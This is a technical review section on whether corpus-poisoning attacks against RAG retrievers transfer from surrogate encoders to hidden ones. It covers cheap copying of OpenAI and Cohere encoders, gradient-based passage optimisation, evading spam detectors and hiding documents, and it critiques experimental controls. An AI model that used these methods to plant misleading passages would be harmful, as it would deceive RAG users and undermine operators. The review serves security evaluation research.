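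The researchers expected an attack using the target's own gradients to do considerably better, with the trained surrogate falling between that attack and the untrained ranker. The comparison in the table doesn't include such an attack, so it can't show how much of the gap imitation closed. The Topic-FlipRAG table gives only a rough idea of the gap, because its visible and hidden models were different.

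The collection was also small, at 2,000 documents. The attack became slightly less effective when the researchers enlarged the collection to 100,000 documents, which is still far smaller than the Natural Questions collection.

An attacker may not need a surrogate to get a document to the top of the retrieval results. FlippedRAG acknowledges that PoisonedRAG, which uses no surrogate, raised a document's ranking more than its own method did. FlippedRAG's optimised phrase was harder to detect, however. At one setting, a spam detector flagged 98.0% of the PoisonedRAG documents, 24.8% of the FlippedRAG documents and 7.2% of the unaltered ones. An operator who removed every flagged document would miss about three-quarters of the FlippedRAG documents and still lose some legitimate ones.

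### Copying a commercial encoder

Many search systems use an encoder that its developer also sells to the public as a service. An attacker who knows which encoder a system uses can study it without contacting that system. The service returns the whole embedding of any text, which is much more informative than a list of three retrieved passages.

Tamber and colleagues used this access to copy the OpenAI and Cohere encoders. They obtained embeddings for about 8.7 million queries and passages from MS MARCO, a public collection of web searches, and trained BERT models to produce embeddings that pointed in the same direction as the originals. The embeddings cost about $88 from OpenAI and $68 from Cohere. Training the larger BERT model took 268 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300.

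The table shows the ranking quality of the originals and the larger copies, measured by nDCG@10. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the list.

| Test | OpenAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO: original encoder | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| MS MARCO: copy | 68.8 | 71.8 |
| 17 other datasets: original encoder | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 17 other datasets: copy | 46.7 | 47.1 |
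| 17 other datasets: copy for queries, original for passages | 47.4 | 51.9 |
| 17 other datasets: original for queries, copy for passages | 49.7 | 47.3 |

The copies were close to the originals on the kind of text they had been trained on, but clearly worse on other text. A surrogate for a system that holds medical or legal documents will therefore probably be worse than the MS MARCO scores suggest.

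Tamber and colleagues concluded that Cohere's encoder was easier to copy than OpenAI's, and they suspect this was because it shared a base with their BERT models. On MS MARCO, a smaller copy trained on 100,000 Cohere embeddings scored 67.5, while one trained on 400,000 OpenAI embeddings scored 64.9. They advise companies to build encoders on a base that outsiders can't guess.

For corpus poisoning, the last row of the table matters most, because the attacker edits passages but not queries. In that row, the OpenAI copy lost 2.8 points relative to its original and the Cohere copy lost 5.5, even though Cohere's encoder was easier to copy overall. Tamber and colleagues mention planted passages as one reason to steal an encoder, but they did not test any attack. The high scores show that the copies can search well, but not that passages optimised on them would transfer.

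Someone with this kind of access can also check a finished passage on the real encoder before planting it, by requesting its embedding and comparing it with those of likely queries. This check isn't possible in a pure transfer attack.

### Similar rankings do not guarantee similar gradients

The usual check on a surrogate compares its rankings of ordinary passages with the target's. But HotFlip relies on the surrogate to correctly predict how the target's score will change when one token replaces another, and a surrogate can pass the ranking test and still get this wrong.

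Suppose two numbers, x and y, describe each passage. For a certain query, the target's score is x − 2y and the surrogate's is x + 2y. If y is zero in every ordinary passage, the two models score each ordinary passage identically, so their rankings agree perfectly. But the gradients are (1, −2) for the target and (1, 2) for the surrogate. The attacker considers two replacements, one that raises x by 1 and another that raises y by 1. These raise the surrogate's score by 1 and 2, so the attacker chooses the second, which lowers the target's score by 2.

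Surrogates are usually trained on readable text, while HotFlip tries combinations of tokens that nobody would write. The training data therefore contain little evidence of how the target scores such combinations, and the optimisation favours those that the surrogate overrates. More ordinary queries would make the two models' rankings agree better but might not correct this. An attacker who can get scores or embeddings from the target could add altered passages to the training data, and could test agreement by changing single tokens and checking whether both models' scores move in the same direction.

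Some differences between the models are harmless. If the surrogate's scores were always twice the target's, its gradients would be twice as long but point in the same direction, so HotFlip would choose the same tokens.

The FlippedRAG results are also a reason not to use overlap as a predictor. ANCE had the lowest overlap with its surrogate, yet imitation added 8.5 percentage points to the share of its documents that moved up, compared with about 5 for the other two retrievers. Three retrievers are too few to establish a pattern, and some may be easier for any attack to influence.

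Xi, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *RIPRAG*, object to surrogate attacks in general because performance drops sharply when the surrogate differs from the real retriever. Their own attack learns from the target's answers instead. The same weakness makes surrogate attacks difficult to use as security tests. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* points out that a poor surrogate can make a retriever look much safer than it is, since an attack may fail because of the surrogate. Its black-box tests therefore train no surrogate and move finished passages from one retriever to another.

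## How often the text still works on a different encoder

Researchers can measure transfer directly by testing passages optimized against one retriever on another, without estimating how closely the two models' gradients agree. They usually do this for every pair in a group of encoders and arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each encoder that supplied the gradients (the source) and a column for each encoder used to search the collection (the target). The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, show white-box results, and all the other cells show transfer.

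In *POISONCRAFT*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) planted passages meant to make a RAG system recommend a particular website. Their grid of results for two open encoders shows the share of Natural Questions queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top 50.

| Passages optimised on | Contriever as target | SimCSE as target |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 69.0% | 5.1% |
| SimCSE | 20.6% | 41.8% |

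Passages optimised on Contriever lost almost all their effect on SimCSE, while those optimised on SimCSE kept about half of theirs on Contriever. This difference probably has more to do with the target encoders than the source encoders, since Contriever is unusually easy to attack. A transfer rate is therefore easier to interpret alongside the target's white-box rate, the diagonal figure in the same column.

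The diagonal also affects how informative a failed transfer is. With the faster version of HotFlip described earlier, 50 passages succeeded for 99.4% of queries on Contriever but only 12.0% on DPR-nq. If both sets fail on a third encoder, the failure of the Contriever passages is more informative because they worked well on their own encoder.

A grid can exaggerate the loss if the experimenter measures the diagonal on token lists and the other cells on text. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point out that an optimiser works on a list of tokens, while an attacker plants text. When the target's software splits that text again, it may produce different tokens from the ones the attacker chose. They give this as the main reason the program of Zhong and colleagues did badly in some of their white-box tests. Their own attack, GASLITE, discards any replacement that would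 not survive conversion to text and back.

### HotFlip passages on other encoders

Zhong and colleagues addressed transfer in one paragraph of their 2023 paper. Their passages succeeded for less than 0.5% of queries when moved between similar models, such as Contriever and Contriever-ms, and for none when moved between different families of models. The researchers concluded that transfer would be hard to use against a real system whose parameters are unknown.

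The result for Contriever-ms is more surprising. This model is just Contriever with further training, so the two share an architecture and a vocabulary, and Contriever-ms is also easy to attack using its own gradients. Yet the further training alone was enough to make the passages useless against it.

In 2025, Li and colleagues tested every pairing of seven encoders: the five from the original study, plus TAS-B and Dragon+. They optimised sets of 10 and 50 passages on each encoder, planted each set in the Natural Questions collection, and searched it with all seven, again looking at the top 20. Across the 42 pairs of different encoders, most transfer rates were 0.0% and the rest were barely higher, both with the original program and with their faster version. They report the same outcome on MS MARCO but don't give the figures.

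They say Zhong and colleagues left this question open, but they overlook the paragraph in the earlier paper. Their grid is better read as an independent confirmation, with more encoders and a second implementation.

The collection holds about 2.7 million passages. If the 50 planted passages had been ordinary ones picked at random, at least one would have reached the top 20 by chance for about 0.04% of queries, or roughly one of the 3,452 test queries. A rate of 0.0% is therefore about what an attacker could expect from unoptimised text.

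Zhong and colleagues also tested their Contriever passages on BM25, a retriever that matches words. None of the 50 passages reached the top 20 for any query. Ordinary word overlap therefore does not explain their success on Contriever, since it would have helped them on BM25 too. The researchers also attacked BM25 directly by searching for the passage with the highest average BM25 score over a group of queries. This produced texts such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, which also failed for every query.

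### A new collection is not a new encoder

Zhong and colleagues reported that their passages transferred to new collections, but they used Contriever as the retriever throughout. Across eight new collections, the success rate ranged from 69.6% on ArguAna to 100% on a set of questions that require several facts. Passages of the same kind had success rates near zero when the collection stayed the same and the encoder changed.

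Ben-Tov and Sharif tested transfer to a new collection. They optimised ten passages on MiniLM, using web-search queries about Harry Potter, and planted them among the text of the seven novels in Open WebUI, a popular chat program with retrieval. They then asked 20 new questions about the character. For 65% of the questions, at least one of the passages was among the three that the program retrieved. Without the optimised words, the same hostile statement was retrieved for only 5%. The researchers did not control how the program split the text into chunks. But Open WebUI uses MiniLM by default, so the test used the same encoder that had supplied the gradients.

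Ben-Tov and Sharif report that GASLITE also works on newer encoders built from large language models, including Qwen3-Embedding and Stella. They ran the optimisation again on each encoder with its own gradients, so this result shows that the method works on many models but doesn't show that a text optimised on one encoder works on another.

### The unoptimised passage as a control

A planted passage can do well on a second encoder for two reasons. The optimisation may have carried over, or the passage may have been relevant to the query from the start. Any competent encoder gives a high rank to a passage that discusses the subject of a query or repeats its words. To separate the two, an experimenter has to plant the passage without the optimised words, search with the same target, and subtract:

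gain = success of the optimised passage on the target − success of the unoptimised passage on the target

Suppose the target returns the optimised passage for 65% of queries. If it returns the unoptimised passage for 10%, optimisation added 55 percentage points, even though the target played no part in it. If it returns the unoptimised passage for 63%, optimisation added only 2 points, and the 65% is mostly due to the passage's relevance. If it returns the unoptimised passage for close to 100%, there is almost no room for a gain, so the test can't detect transfer.

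Ben-Tov and Sharif's white-box tests show how high the control can score when the attacker knows the query. For each of about 50 queries, they planted a toxic statement among the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO and checked whether it reached the top ten. The statement alone never did. For the control, they added the query to the statement without using gradients. The table compares this control with Zhong and colleagues' HotFlip program, which used each target's own gradients.

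| Encoder | Statement plus query, no gradient | Statement plus HotFlip text |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 96% | 49% |
| Arctic | 90% | 100% |
| E5 | 59% | 35% |
| Contriever-ms | 59% | 73% |
| GTR-T5 | 57% | 27% |
| mMPNet | 45% | 98% |
| MiniLM | 33% | 100% |
| aMPNet | 33% | 100% |
| ANCE | 31% | 100% |

On three of the nine encoders, copying out the query worked better than HotFlip with full access to the model. GASLITE beat both and ranked its passage first for every query on every encoder. But an attacker who knows the query can reach the top ten between 31% and 96% of the time, depending on the encoder, just by copying it, without a surrogate. A surrogate attack on a known query therefore has to beat the copying rate on the same target to show that its gradients helped.

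The spread in that column is another reason to run the control on the target rather than the surrogate. The same recipe worked three times as often on Contriever as on ANCE, so subtracting a control measured on one from a result measured on the other would give a meaningless gain.

The control is much lower with unseen queries. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked the whole range of MS MARCO queries with up to 100 passages, neither the bare statements nor statements padded with sample queries reached the top 100. The HotFlip grids also used unseen queries but had no control. This matters little for the grids because their transfer rates were already near zero, but it matters a great deal for the studies that report high rates.

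### High transfer rates for known queries

*SilentRetrieval* reports the highest transfer rates to commercial encoders. Its attack writes one document for each query. It starts with the passage that already ranks first for that query, edits the words with Contriever's gradients while keeping perplexity low, and adds a sentence containing the false answer. The finished documents reached the top ten for 84.6% of queries on Contriever and for an average of 64.7% on five other retrievers, including BGE-base (67.3%), OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 (64.7%) and Cohere's embed-v3 (57.2%). To test the commercial encoders, the researchers used the real models to rebuild the index of the whole collection, including the planted documents.

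The figures show that an attacker who knows the query can often get an unknown encoder to retrieve a fluent document on the right subject. On these five retrievers, 35% to 44% of the answers also endorsed the false claim, as judged by a language model.

It is harder to tell how much Contriever's gradients contributed. The starting passage was the best match for the query in a collection of 361,000, so other good encoders would probably rank it highly too. *SilentRetrieval* ran the right control, a document with the false sentence added but no gradient edits, only on Contriever. The control reached the top ten for 38.2% of queries, so the edits added 46 points on the model that supplied the gradients. If the control did equally well on the other five retrievers, the edits added about 26 points, which would be strong evidence of transfer. If it reached 60% on them, the gain was under 5 points.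 The nine encoders in the previous table differed by more than that, so neither possibility can be ruled out.

Another test in the same paper used random passages from the collection as starting points, which lowered the success rate on Contriever by 22 points. Repeating that test on the other retrievers would show how well the attack transfers when the starting text isn't already relevant.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report even higher rates in *Joint-GCG* and give the figures needed to check them. Their attack combines the gradients of a retriever and a language model to create a single 32-token insertion that both gets a document retrieved and leads the language model to a chosen false answer. As in *SilentRetrieval*, the attacker knows the query and plants one document for it. The researchers optimised documents with either Contriever or BGE, tested them on the other encoder, and describe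 the transfer as strong in both directions.

The table compares those results with those for the unoptimised document and two rival attacks, LIAR and a version of GCG. LIAR alternates between optimising for the retriever and for the language model, while the GCG version optimises only for the false answer, not for retrieval. All figures are retrieval success rates on MS MARCO.

| Document | Contriever as target | BGE as target |
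|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 98% | 70% |
| GCG, made in a system with the other encoder | 97% | 84% |
| LIAR, optimised on the other encoder | 94% | 86% |
| Joint-GCG, optimised on the other encoder | 96% | 87% |
| Joint-GCG, optimised on the target itself | 100% | 99% |

The 96% on Contriever is not evidence of transfer. Contriever already returned the document for 98% of queries before optimisation, so optimising it on BGE either had no effect or slightly reduced how often Contriever returned it.

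With Contriever's gradients, the attack's result on BGE rose from 70% to 87%, a gain of 17 points, compared with 29 when it used BGE's own gradients. But the GCG documents reached 84% without any retriever's gradients, so Contriever's may account for as little as 3 of the 17 points. Even that difference is uncertain, because GCG documents made in a system that used BGE reached only 73% on BGE, 11 points below those made with Contriever. Retrieval gradients can't explain this gap, since GCG used none. It seems that changing 32 tokens for other reasons can affect a document's rank on BGE more than the surrogate's gradients appear to.

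For the final answers, Wang and colleagues used this kind of control by reporting success rates among queries for which the unoptimised document had failed, alongside the overall rates. Doing the same for retrieval on the second encoder would show how many queries began to succeed after optimisation on the surrogate and how many began to fail. The difference between two averages shows only the net change.

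### Thousands of passages for unseen queries

The POISONCRAFT grid at the start of this section comes from a harder test, in which the attacker doesn't know the queries. Shao and colleagues used 690 Natural Questions queries to optimise their passages and the other 2,762 to measure success. They grouped the 690 queries into 14 topics and made passages for each topic. Each passage begins with a fixed text that recommends the website, followed by ten words common in queries and an ending of roughly 50 to 85 tokens optimised with GCG.

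They also tested three OpenAI encoders, whose parameters are hidden. The table includes a HotFlip attack adapted from Zhong and colleagues.

| Target | POISONCRAFT, from Contriever | POISONCRAFT, from SimCSE | HotFlip, from Contriever | HotFlip, from SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-ada-002 | 4.1% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 3.2% | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 5.4% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 2.2% |

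Shao and colleagues conclude that their attack remains effective across retrievers. It beat HotFlip in every comparison, by a factor of two to four, and its success rates were well above the 0.0% that Li and colleagues found for most pairs of encoders. But the test was much easier. Shao and colleagues planted about 13,400 passages, or 0.5% of the collection, while Li and colleagues planted at most 50. A passage also had to reach only the top 50 instead of the top 20.

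The chance rate is correspondingly higher. If a share p of the collection consists of planted passages that are neither better nor worse than the rest, the probability that at least one appears in the top k is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.5% and k at 50, this is about 22%, so at least one of 13,400 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages would have appeared in the results for more than a fifth of the queries. The optimised passages appeared for only 3% to 6% of queries on OpenAI's encoders, which means these encoders ranked them well below typical text. Planting ordinary passages would not be a useful attack, because they would not advertise a website. But when an attacker plants this much text, a rate above zero is not evidence of transfer. Even the 20.6% for passages moved from SimCSE to Contriever is no higher than the chance rate, whereas both white-box rates are far above it.

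POISONCRAFT's own control removes the optimised ending from each passage, but this also removes all variety of subject. The rest of the text is the same in every passage, so the control consists of thousands of copies of one passage. These copies almost never reached the top 20 on Contriever or SimCSE, with a highest rate of 0.07%. Because the control removes both variety and optimisation, this low rate is weaker evidence that the optimisation transfers than it first appears.

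A better comparison is with the version of PoisonedRAG that Shao and colleagues adapted for their task. It planted the same number of passages but filled them with the attacker's sample queries, without using gradients. On SimCSE, its passages reached the top 20 for 4.6% of queries, while POISONCRAFT passages made with Contriever reached the top 50 for 5.1%. Since a success rate can only rise as the list gets longer, the surrogate's gradients added at most about half a percentage point. With SimCSE as the surrogate and Contriever as the target, PoisonedRAG reached the top 20 for 12.8% of queries and POISONCRAFT reached the top 50 for 20.6%, so the gain was at most 8 points. Shao and colleagues do not report this comparison for the OpenAI encoders, but they say transfer between retrievers still needs improvement.

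### Hiding a document instead of promoting one

*Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds ten tokens to the end of an existing document so that searches no longer find it. The attacker knows neither the queries nor anything about the retriever. The surrogate is Qwen1.5-4B, a general language model, which also writes sample queries that a reader might use to look for the document. The attack then alternates between choosing added tokens that move the document away from the sample queries and altering the queries to move them back towards the document. This is meant to make the tokens work against queries that the attacker did not foresee.

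The researchers tested the same altered documents on seven retrievers built from language models, using questions on economics, psychology, biology and robotics. The table shows the average share of relevant documents that each retriever placed in its top 50.

| Target | Before the attack | After the attack | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% | 6.7 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% | 4.2 |
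| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | 2.6 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | 2.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% | 2.0 |
| Granite-Embedding-r2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% | 0.4 |

So one text had some effect on at least six different retrievers, which no HotFlip passage in the earlier grids achieved. The effects were modest, though, and the retrievers still found most of the documents they had found before the attack. The largest drop was on the larger version of the surrogate. This fits the idea that attacks transfer better within a family, but Qwen3-Embedding, which comes from a later series by the same developer, was the least affected. Li, Cao and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-Embedding's training included some protection against inserted text.

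The attack's gradients transferred best when it compared documents and queries only by their token embeddings, before the surrogate's later layers had processed them. The average drop on Qwen1.5-7B was 6.7 points with this standard form of the attack and 0.8 points when it used the surrogate's final output instead. On Jina and EmbeddingGemma, the choice changed the drop by about one point or less. An attacker who followed the usual procedure of optimising on the complete encoder would therefore have seen little effect even on a close relative of the surrogate.

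An attack that hides documents should be compared with adding random text as well as with leaving the document unaltered, because ten irrelevant words might lower a document's rank on any retriever, even without optimisation. The main comparison did not include an attack that simply added ten random tokens, so irrelevant text may account for some of the drop. The wording of the added text clearly matters, however. When the researchers asked a language model to write words that would make a document harder to find, the added text made it easier to find on all seven retrievers, probably because the model wrote about the document's subject.

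These results are consistent with HotFlip's failures, because hiding a document is easier than promoting one. A document ranked 45th leaves the top 50 if it falls six places, and almost any change that makes it less like the query will help. A planted passage on another subject has to outrank nearly the whole collection, which few changes can achieve.

Li, Cao and colleagues tried the harder task in a small test, reversing the attack to promote one randomly chosen economics document for all the economics queries. The rate at which the document reached the top 50 rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, which they describe as a doubled but still limited effect. This is close to Zhong and colleagues' result for similar encoders, although the method and models are quite different.

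### Which differences in design matter

The reported rates range from 0% to 96%, depending mostly on what the attacker knew and what the passage contained before optimisation. In *SilentRetrieval* and *Joint-GCG*, the attacker knew the query and started with a document that at least one encoder already ranked highly for it. In the HotFlip grids, the attacker did not know the test queries and replaced the passage's words until little of its original meaning remained. When the optimisation had no effect on a second encoder, nothing else in those passages made them rank highly.

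Readable text helps a passage work on an unknown encoder when the text is relevant to the query. POISONCRAFT starts every passage with a readable sentence, but that sentence advertises a website and is unrelated to the user's question. The passages transferred poorly. Because relevant text helps by itself, including it makes the transfer of the gradient-based changes harder to measure.

These studies always combine knowledge of the query with relevant starting text, so the effects of the two can't be separated. An experiment could separate them by starting from an irrelevant passage, optimising it for a single known query, and testing it on other encoders. The unoptimised passage, used as a control, would have a success rate close to zero, as the bare statements did in Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests. Any success would therefore come from the optimisation or from query words that it happened to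 insert. A second control containing only those words would show which was responsible.

The length of the result list and the number of planted passages matter mainly when the success rate is low. A success rate of 5% would be far above the 0.04% expected by chance with 50 passages and a top 20, but below chance with 13,400 passages and a top 50.

The table lists each result next to its best available control. A control measured on a different model or with a shorter list can't simply be subtracted from the result.

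| Study | Surrogate | Target | Goal | Control without the surrogate's gradients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever and others | Similar encoders; other families | Top 20, unseen queries | None reported | Under 0.5%; 0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever | BM25 | Top 20, unseen queries, 50 passages | None reported | 0% |
| Li and colleagues | Each of seven encoders | The other six | Top 20, unseen queries, 10 or 50 passages | None reported; chance is at most about 0.04% | Mostly 0.0% |
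| *SilentRetrieval* | Contriever | Five retrievers, two of them commercial | Top 10, one known query | 38.2%, on Contriever only | 57.2% to 72.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | BGE | Contriever | Retrieval, one known query | 98% | 96% |
| Wang and colleagues | Contriever | BGE | Retrieval, one known query | 70% unoptimised; 84% with no retrieval gradient | 87% |
| Shao and colleagues | Contriever | SimCSE | Top 50, unseen queries, 0.5% of the collection | 4.6%, in the top 20 | 5.1% |
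| Shao and colleagues | SimCSE | Contriever | Top 50, unseen queries, 0.5% of the collection | 12.8%, in the top 20 | 20.6% |
| Shao and colleagues | Contriever or SimCSE | Three OpenAI encoders | Top 50, unseen queries, 0.5% of the collection | None reported; chance is about 22% | 3.2% to 5.7% |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | Qwen1.5-4B | Seven retrievers built from language models | Push a document out of the top 50, unseen queries | Unaltered document: 33.3% to 44.2% found | 0.4 to 6.7 points fewer found |
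| Li, Cao and colleagues | Qwen1.5-4B | Retrieval of one random economics document | Top 50, unseen queries | 0.2% | 0.6% |

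## Why the surrogate's gradient misleads

In the worked example on HotFlip, the surrogate's gradient was (1.0, 0.5), and the attacker chose token A, which lowered the hidden target's score. Suppose the target's gradient at the same position is (−0.2, 1.0), and both models use the same token embeddings. The first-order estimates for the three replacements are then:

| Token | Embedding | Estimated change on the surrogate | Estimated change on the target |
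|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| B | (0, 2) | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| C | (1, 1) | +1.5 | +0.8 |

The best token on the surrogate is the worst on the target, and vice versa. Yet the two models' gradients point in slightly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.26 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction).

If the attacker could move the embedding in any direction, slight agreement between the two models' gradients would be enough. Moving the embedding a distance of 1 along the surrogate's gradient would raise the target's score by about 0.27. But the attacker can only switch to the embeddings of existing tokens, and token A's embedding does not lie in that direction. Switching to token A increases only the first number in the embedding, which raises the surrogate's score and lowers the target's.

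Splitting the target's gradient into two parts shows the size of the error. One part, (0.24, 0.12), is parallel to the surrogate's gradient, and the other, (−0.44, 0.88), is perpendicular to it. For token A, the parallel part contributes +0.48 and the perpendicular part −0.88, for a total of −0.4. The surrogate's gradient lets the attacker maximise the first contribution but contains no information about the second.

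### The best of a whole vocabulary

A real attacker chooses from about 30,000 tokens instead of three. The token with the highest score on the surrogate usually scores well partly for a reason that applies to other encoders too, such as a link to the query's subject, and partly because of a quirk of the surrogate. An attacker who searches more candidates tends to find tokens that benefit from larger quirks.

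A simple statistical model shows how much this reduces the gain on the target. Suppose the effects of all replacements follow a bell curve on both the surrogate and the target, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two sets of effects have correlation r. The token that works best on the surrogate, out of 30,000, gains about 4 there. On average, it gains r times as much on the target, which is about 1 if r is 0.26 and nothing if r is 0.

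Suppose the attacker makes 100 such replacements and the gains add up. The surrogate's score rises by about 400. If r is 0, the changes in the target's score largely cancel, and it usually ends within 20 of where it started. If r is 0.26, the target's score rises by about 100. Weak agreement can therefore produce a large gain if it lasts, but it may not, because each replacement takes the text further from the ordinary writing on which developers train encoders.

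Even a steady gain on the target may not show up in a retrieval success rate. If a passage needs to gain 200 places to enter the top 20, a gain of 100 counts as a failure. So the near-zero transfer rates that Li and colleagues found do not prove that their encoders disagreed about every replacement.

Small differences in similarity can decide whether a passage is retrieved. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested this with full access to the encoder E5. Their attack, GASLITE, normally averages the gradient over several slight variations of the text. Without this step, the passage's average similarity to the queries fell only from 0.975 to 0.966, but the share of queries for which it ranked in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 71.2%.

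### The theory of gradient alignment

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for how much of an attack survives the move to another model. Let g be the target's gradient, ĝ the surrogate's, and ε the size of the change the attacker may make. The best small change on the surrogate is a step of length ε along ĝ. It raises the target's score by about

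ε × |g| × cos(g, ĝ)

where |g| is the length of the target's gradient. A white-box attacker would step along g instead and gain ε × |g|. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box gain that the surrogate attack keeps. In the toy case, a step of length 1 gains 0.27 through the surrogate and 1.02 with the target's own gradient, and the ratio is 0.26.

The formula also helps explain why some models are easy to attack through any surrogate. The length of g depends only on the target, and a target with a longer gradient reacts more strongly to the same change. A third factor is how much the surrogate would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of data. If it would change a lot, the attack may settle on a peak in the score that exists only in that surrogate.

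The derivation assumes that the score changes almost linearly and that the attacker can move in any direction. Neither assumption fits token replacement. Demontis and colleagues also consider attackers who can change only a few features, which is closer to attacking text. Such an attacker picks the features with the largest entries in the surrogate's gradient, and the cosine is no longer the exact ratio.

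### Evidence from images and malware

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on classifiers that distinguished handwritten eights from nines. They trained each surrogate on 5,900 images that the target had not seen, and never queried the target. When two models' gradients were more closely aligned, the changes that fooled them were more alike, and the attack kept more of its strength on the target. Both correlations were statistically significant. Simpler models generally made better surrogates because their scores varied more smoothly, even when the attacker had only a fifth of the surrogate training data.

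A surrogate's gradient can even be better than the target's own. In some experiments where the attacker tampered with training data, the surrogate attack did more damage than the white-box attack. The researchers think this happens because a smoother surrogate can steer the search past weak solutions where it would otherwise get stuck.

Another of their experiments, which is closer to text, attacked Android malware detectors that used 5,000 yes-or-no features of each program. The attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none. Each change was all or nothing, like a token replacement. The main findings held here too, but the surrogate and the target used exactly the same features, which is often untrue of two text encoders.

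Later work on image classifiers supports the theory. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) used a regression to predict a target's accuracy after an attack, and found that gradient similarity and the curvature of the surrogate's loss were both highly significant predictors. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), gradient similarity and smoothness correlated with attack success much more strongly than the surrogate's accuracy did. A surrogate is smooth if its gradient changes little near the starting point. Smoothness may matter even more for text, because replacing a single token moves the embedding a long way, but these tests didn't cover text.

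The results on images also depend heavily on the target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer and an image dataset that researchers used to support each one. It notes that most of these tests used poorly defended targets or allowed large changes to the image. One of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time on an ordinary model but only 2.17% of the time on a model with a defence from 2020. Surrogates with similar defensive training raised success by 6.49 percentage points on average. Two models may therefore need similar training, as well as the same task, before an attack transfers between them.

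Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, explain transfer without comparing gradients. They assume that natural data lie on a thin curved surface inside the space of all inputs. In their model, one component of a classifier classifies data on the surface, and another weakens, and eventually reverses, that classification for inputs further away. They prove that if two classifiers share the second component, inputs off the surface that fool one can also fool the other, even when the surrogate classifies natural data badly. This explains Papernot and colleagues' finding that inaccurate surrogates can still produce successful attacks.

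The theorems are about classifiers whose inputs can change by any amount, and Chen and Liu do not extend them to retrieval. If they also held for retrieval, HotFlip's gibberish, which is far from natural text, would fail to transfer because encoders treat gibberish differently, however well they agree on ordinary passages.

### Comparing two encoders

Calculating the cosine of two gradients requires multiplying their corresponding entries. This makes sense for image classifiers because each entry refers to the same pixel in both gradients. But two text encoders may split a passage into different numbers of tokens, use different vocabularies, and have embeddings of different sizes. Their gradients then have no corresponding entries to compare.

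The cosine between two models' gradients can be misleading even when their vocabularies are identical. If a developer copies the surrogate, rotates every token embedding by 90 degrees, and adjusts the later layers to compensate, token A moves from (2, 0) to (0, 2), and the gradient changes from (1.0, 0.5) to (−0.5, 1.0). The estimated gain for token A is still 2.0, and the estimates for the other tokens don't change. An attacker would choose the same tokens on both models, even though the cosine between the two gradients is 0.

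A better test compares changes in score. The experimenter makes the same set of edits to a text, records how much each edit changes the score on each model, and correlates the two lists. In the toy case, the estimated changes are 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 on the surrogate and −0.4, 2.0 and 0.8 on the target. Their correlation is −1, although the cosine of the gradients is +0.26. This is an extreme example with only three tokens, but it shows that the cosine can be positive even when the two models rank an attacker's possible edits in opposite orders.

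The experimenter can compare the changes that the gradients predict, the real changes, or preferably both. If the real changes agree across the models but the predictions don't, the problem is the first-order estimate, and more trial runs on the surrogate could help. If the real changes disagree, the surrogate is a poor stand-in. The test should include texts from late in the optimisation as well as ordinary ones, since the agreement may weaken as the optimisation proceeds.

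Raw similarity scores are on different scales in different models, so the correlation between two models' score changes, or the ranking of the edits, is more informative than the size of the changes. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, toxic statements unrelated to the query had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.685 on E5 but only 0.016 on MiniLM. Optimised passages reached about 0.97 on both. A gain of 0.1 would therefore close about a third of the gap on E5 and a tenth on MiniLM.

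### Translating gradients between tokenisers

Some attacks need to combine gradients from models with different tokenisers. Joint-GCG, by Wang and colleagues, does this to attack a retriever and a language model with the same inserted text. It approximates each token in the retriever's vocabulary by a mixture of tokens from the language model's vocabulary. It then spreads each token's gradient over its characters and averages the character gradients within each of the language model's tokens.

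This translation made little difference. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the share of questions that received the attacker's answer fell by between 0 and 2.3 percentage points across six combinations of dataset and language model. The drops in their table average about 1 point, although their text gives 2%. Removing the retriever's loss reduced success by 3.3 points on average. Perhaps the attack could work with a badly translated gradient because it tried each shortlisted replacement on both models before accepting it. A pure transfer attacker could not do this, because they cannot try anything on the target.

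Different tokenisers also cause problems after the optimisation. Ben-Tov and Sharif warned that a list of tokens may change when it is converted to text and back. In one of their examples, the fragments "se", "rc" and "itia" come back as "ser", "cit" and "ia", so the encoder receives tokens that the attacker never tested. When they switched off the check that discards such lists, GASLITE's success on E5 fell from 84.6% to 74.4%. The check uses the surrogate's tokeniser, so text that passes it may still split differently on a target with another tokeniser.

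Passages made with HotFlip often contain an encoder's special markers, such as the padding marker. Some systems treat these markers as ordinary characters when they appear in a document, which also changes the tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the HotFlip passages without this precaution, so a system that uses it could be harder to attack than their figures suggest.

These problems barely affect some attacks. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), a study of altering texts to fool classifiers, found that the altered texts sometimes split into different tokens when tokenized again but still fooled the model. A small loss of effectiveness is more likely to matter in retrieval, where a planted passage has to outrank almost the whole collection.

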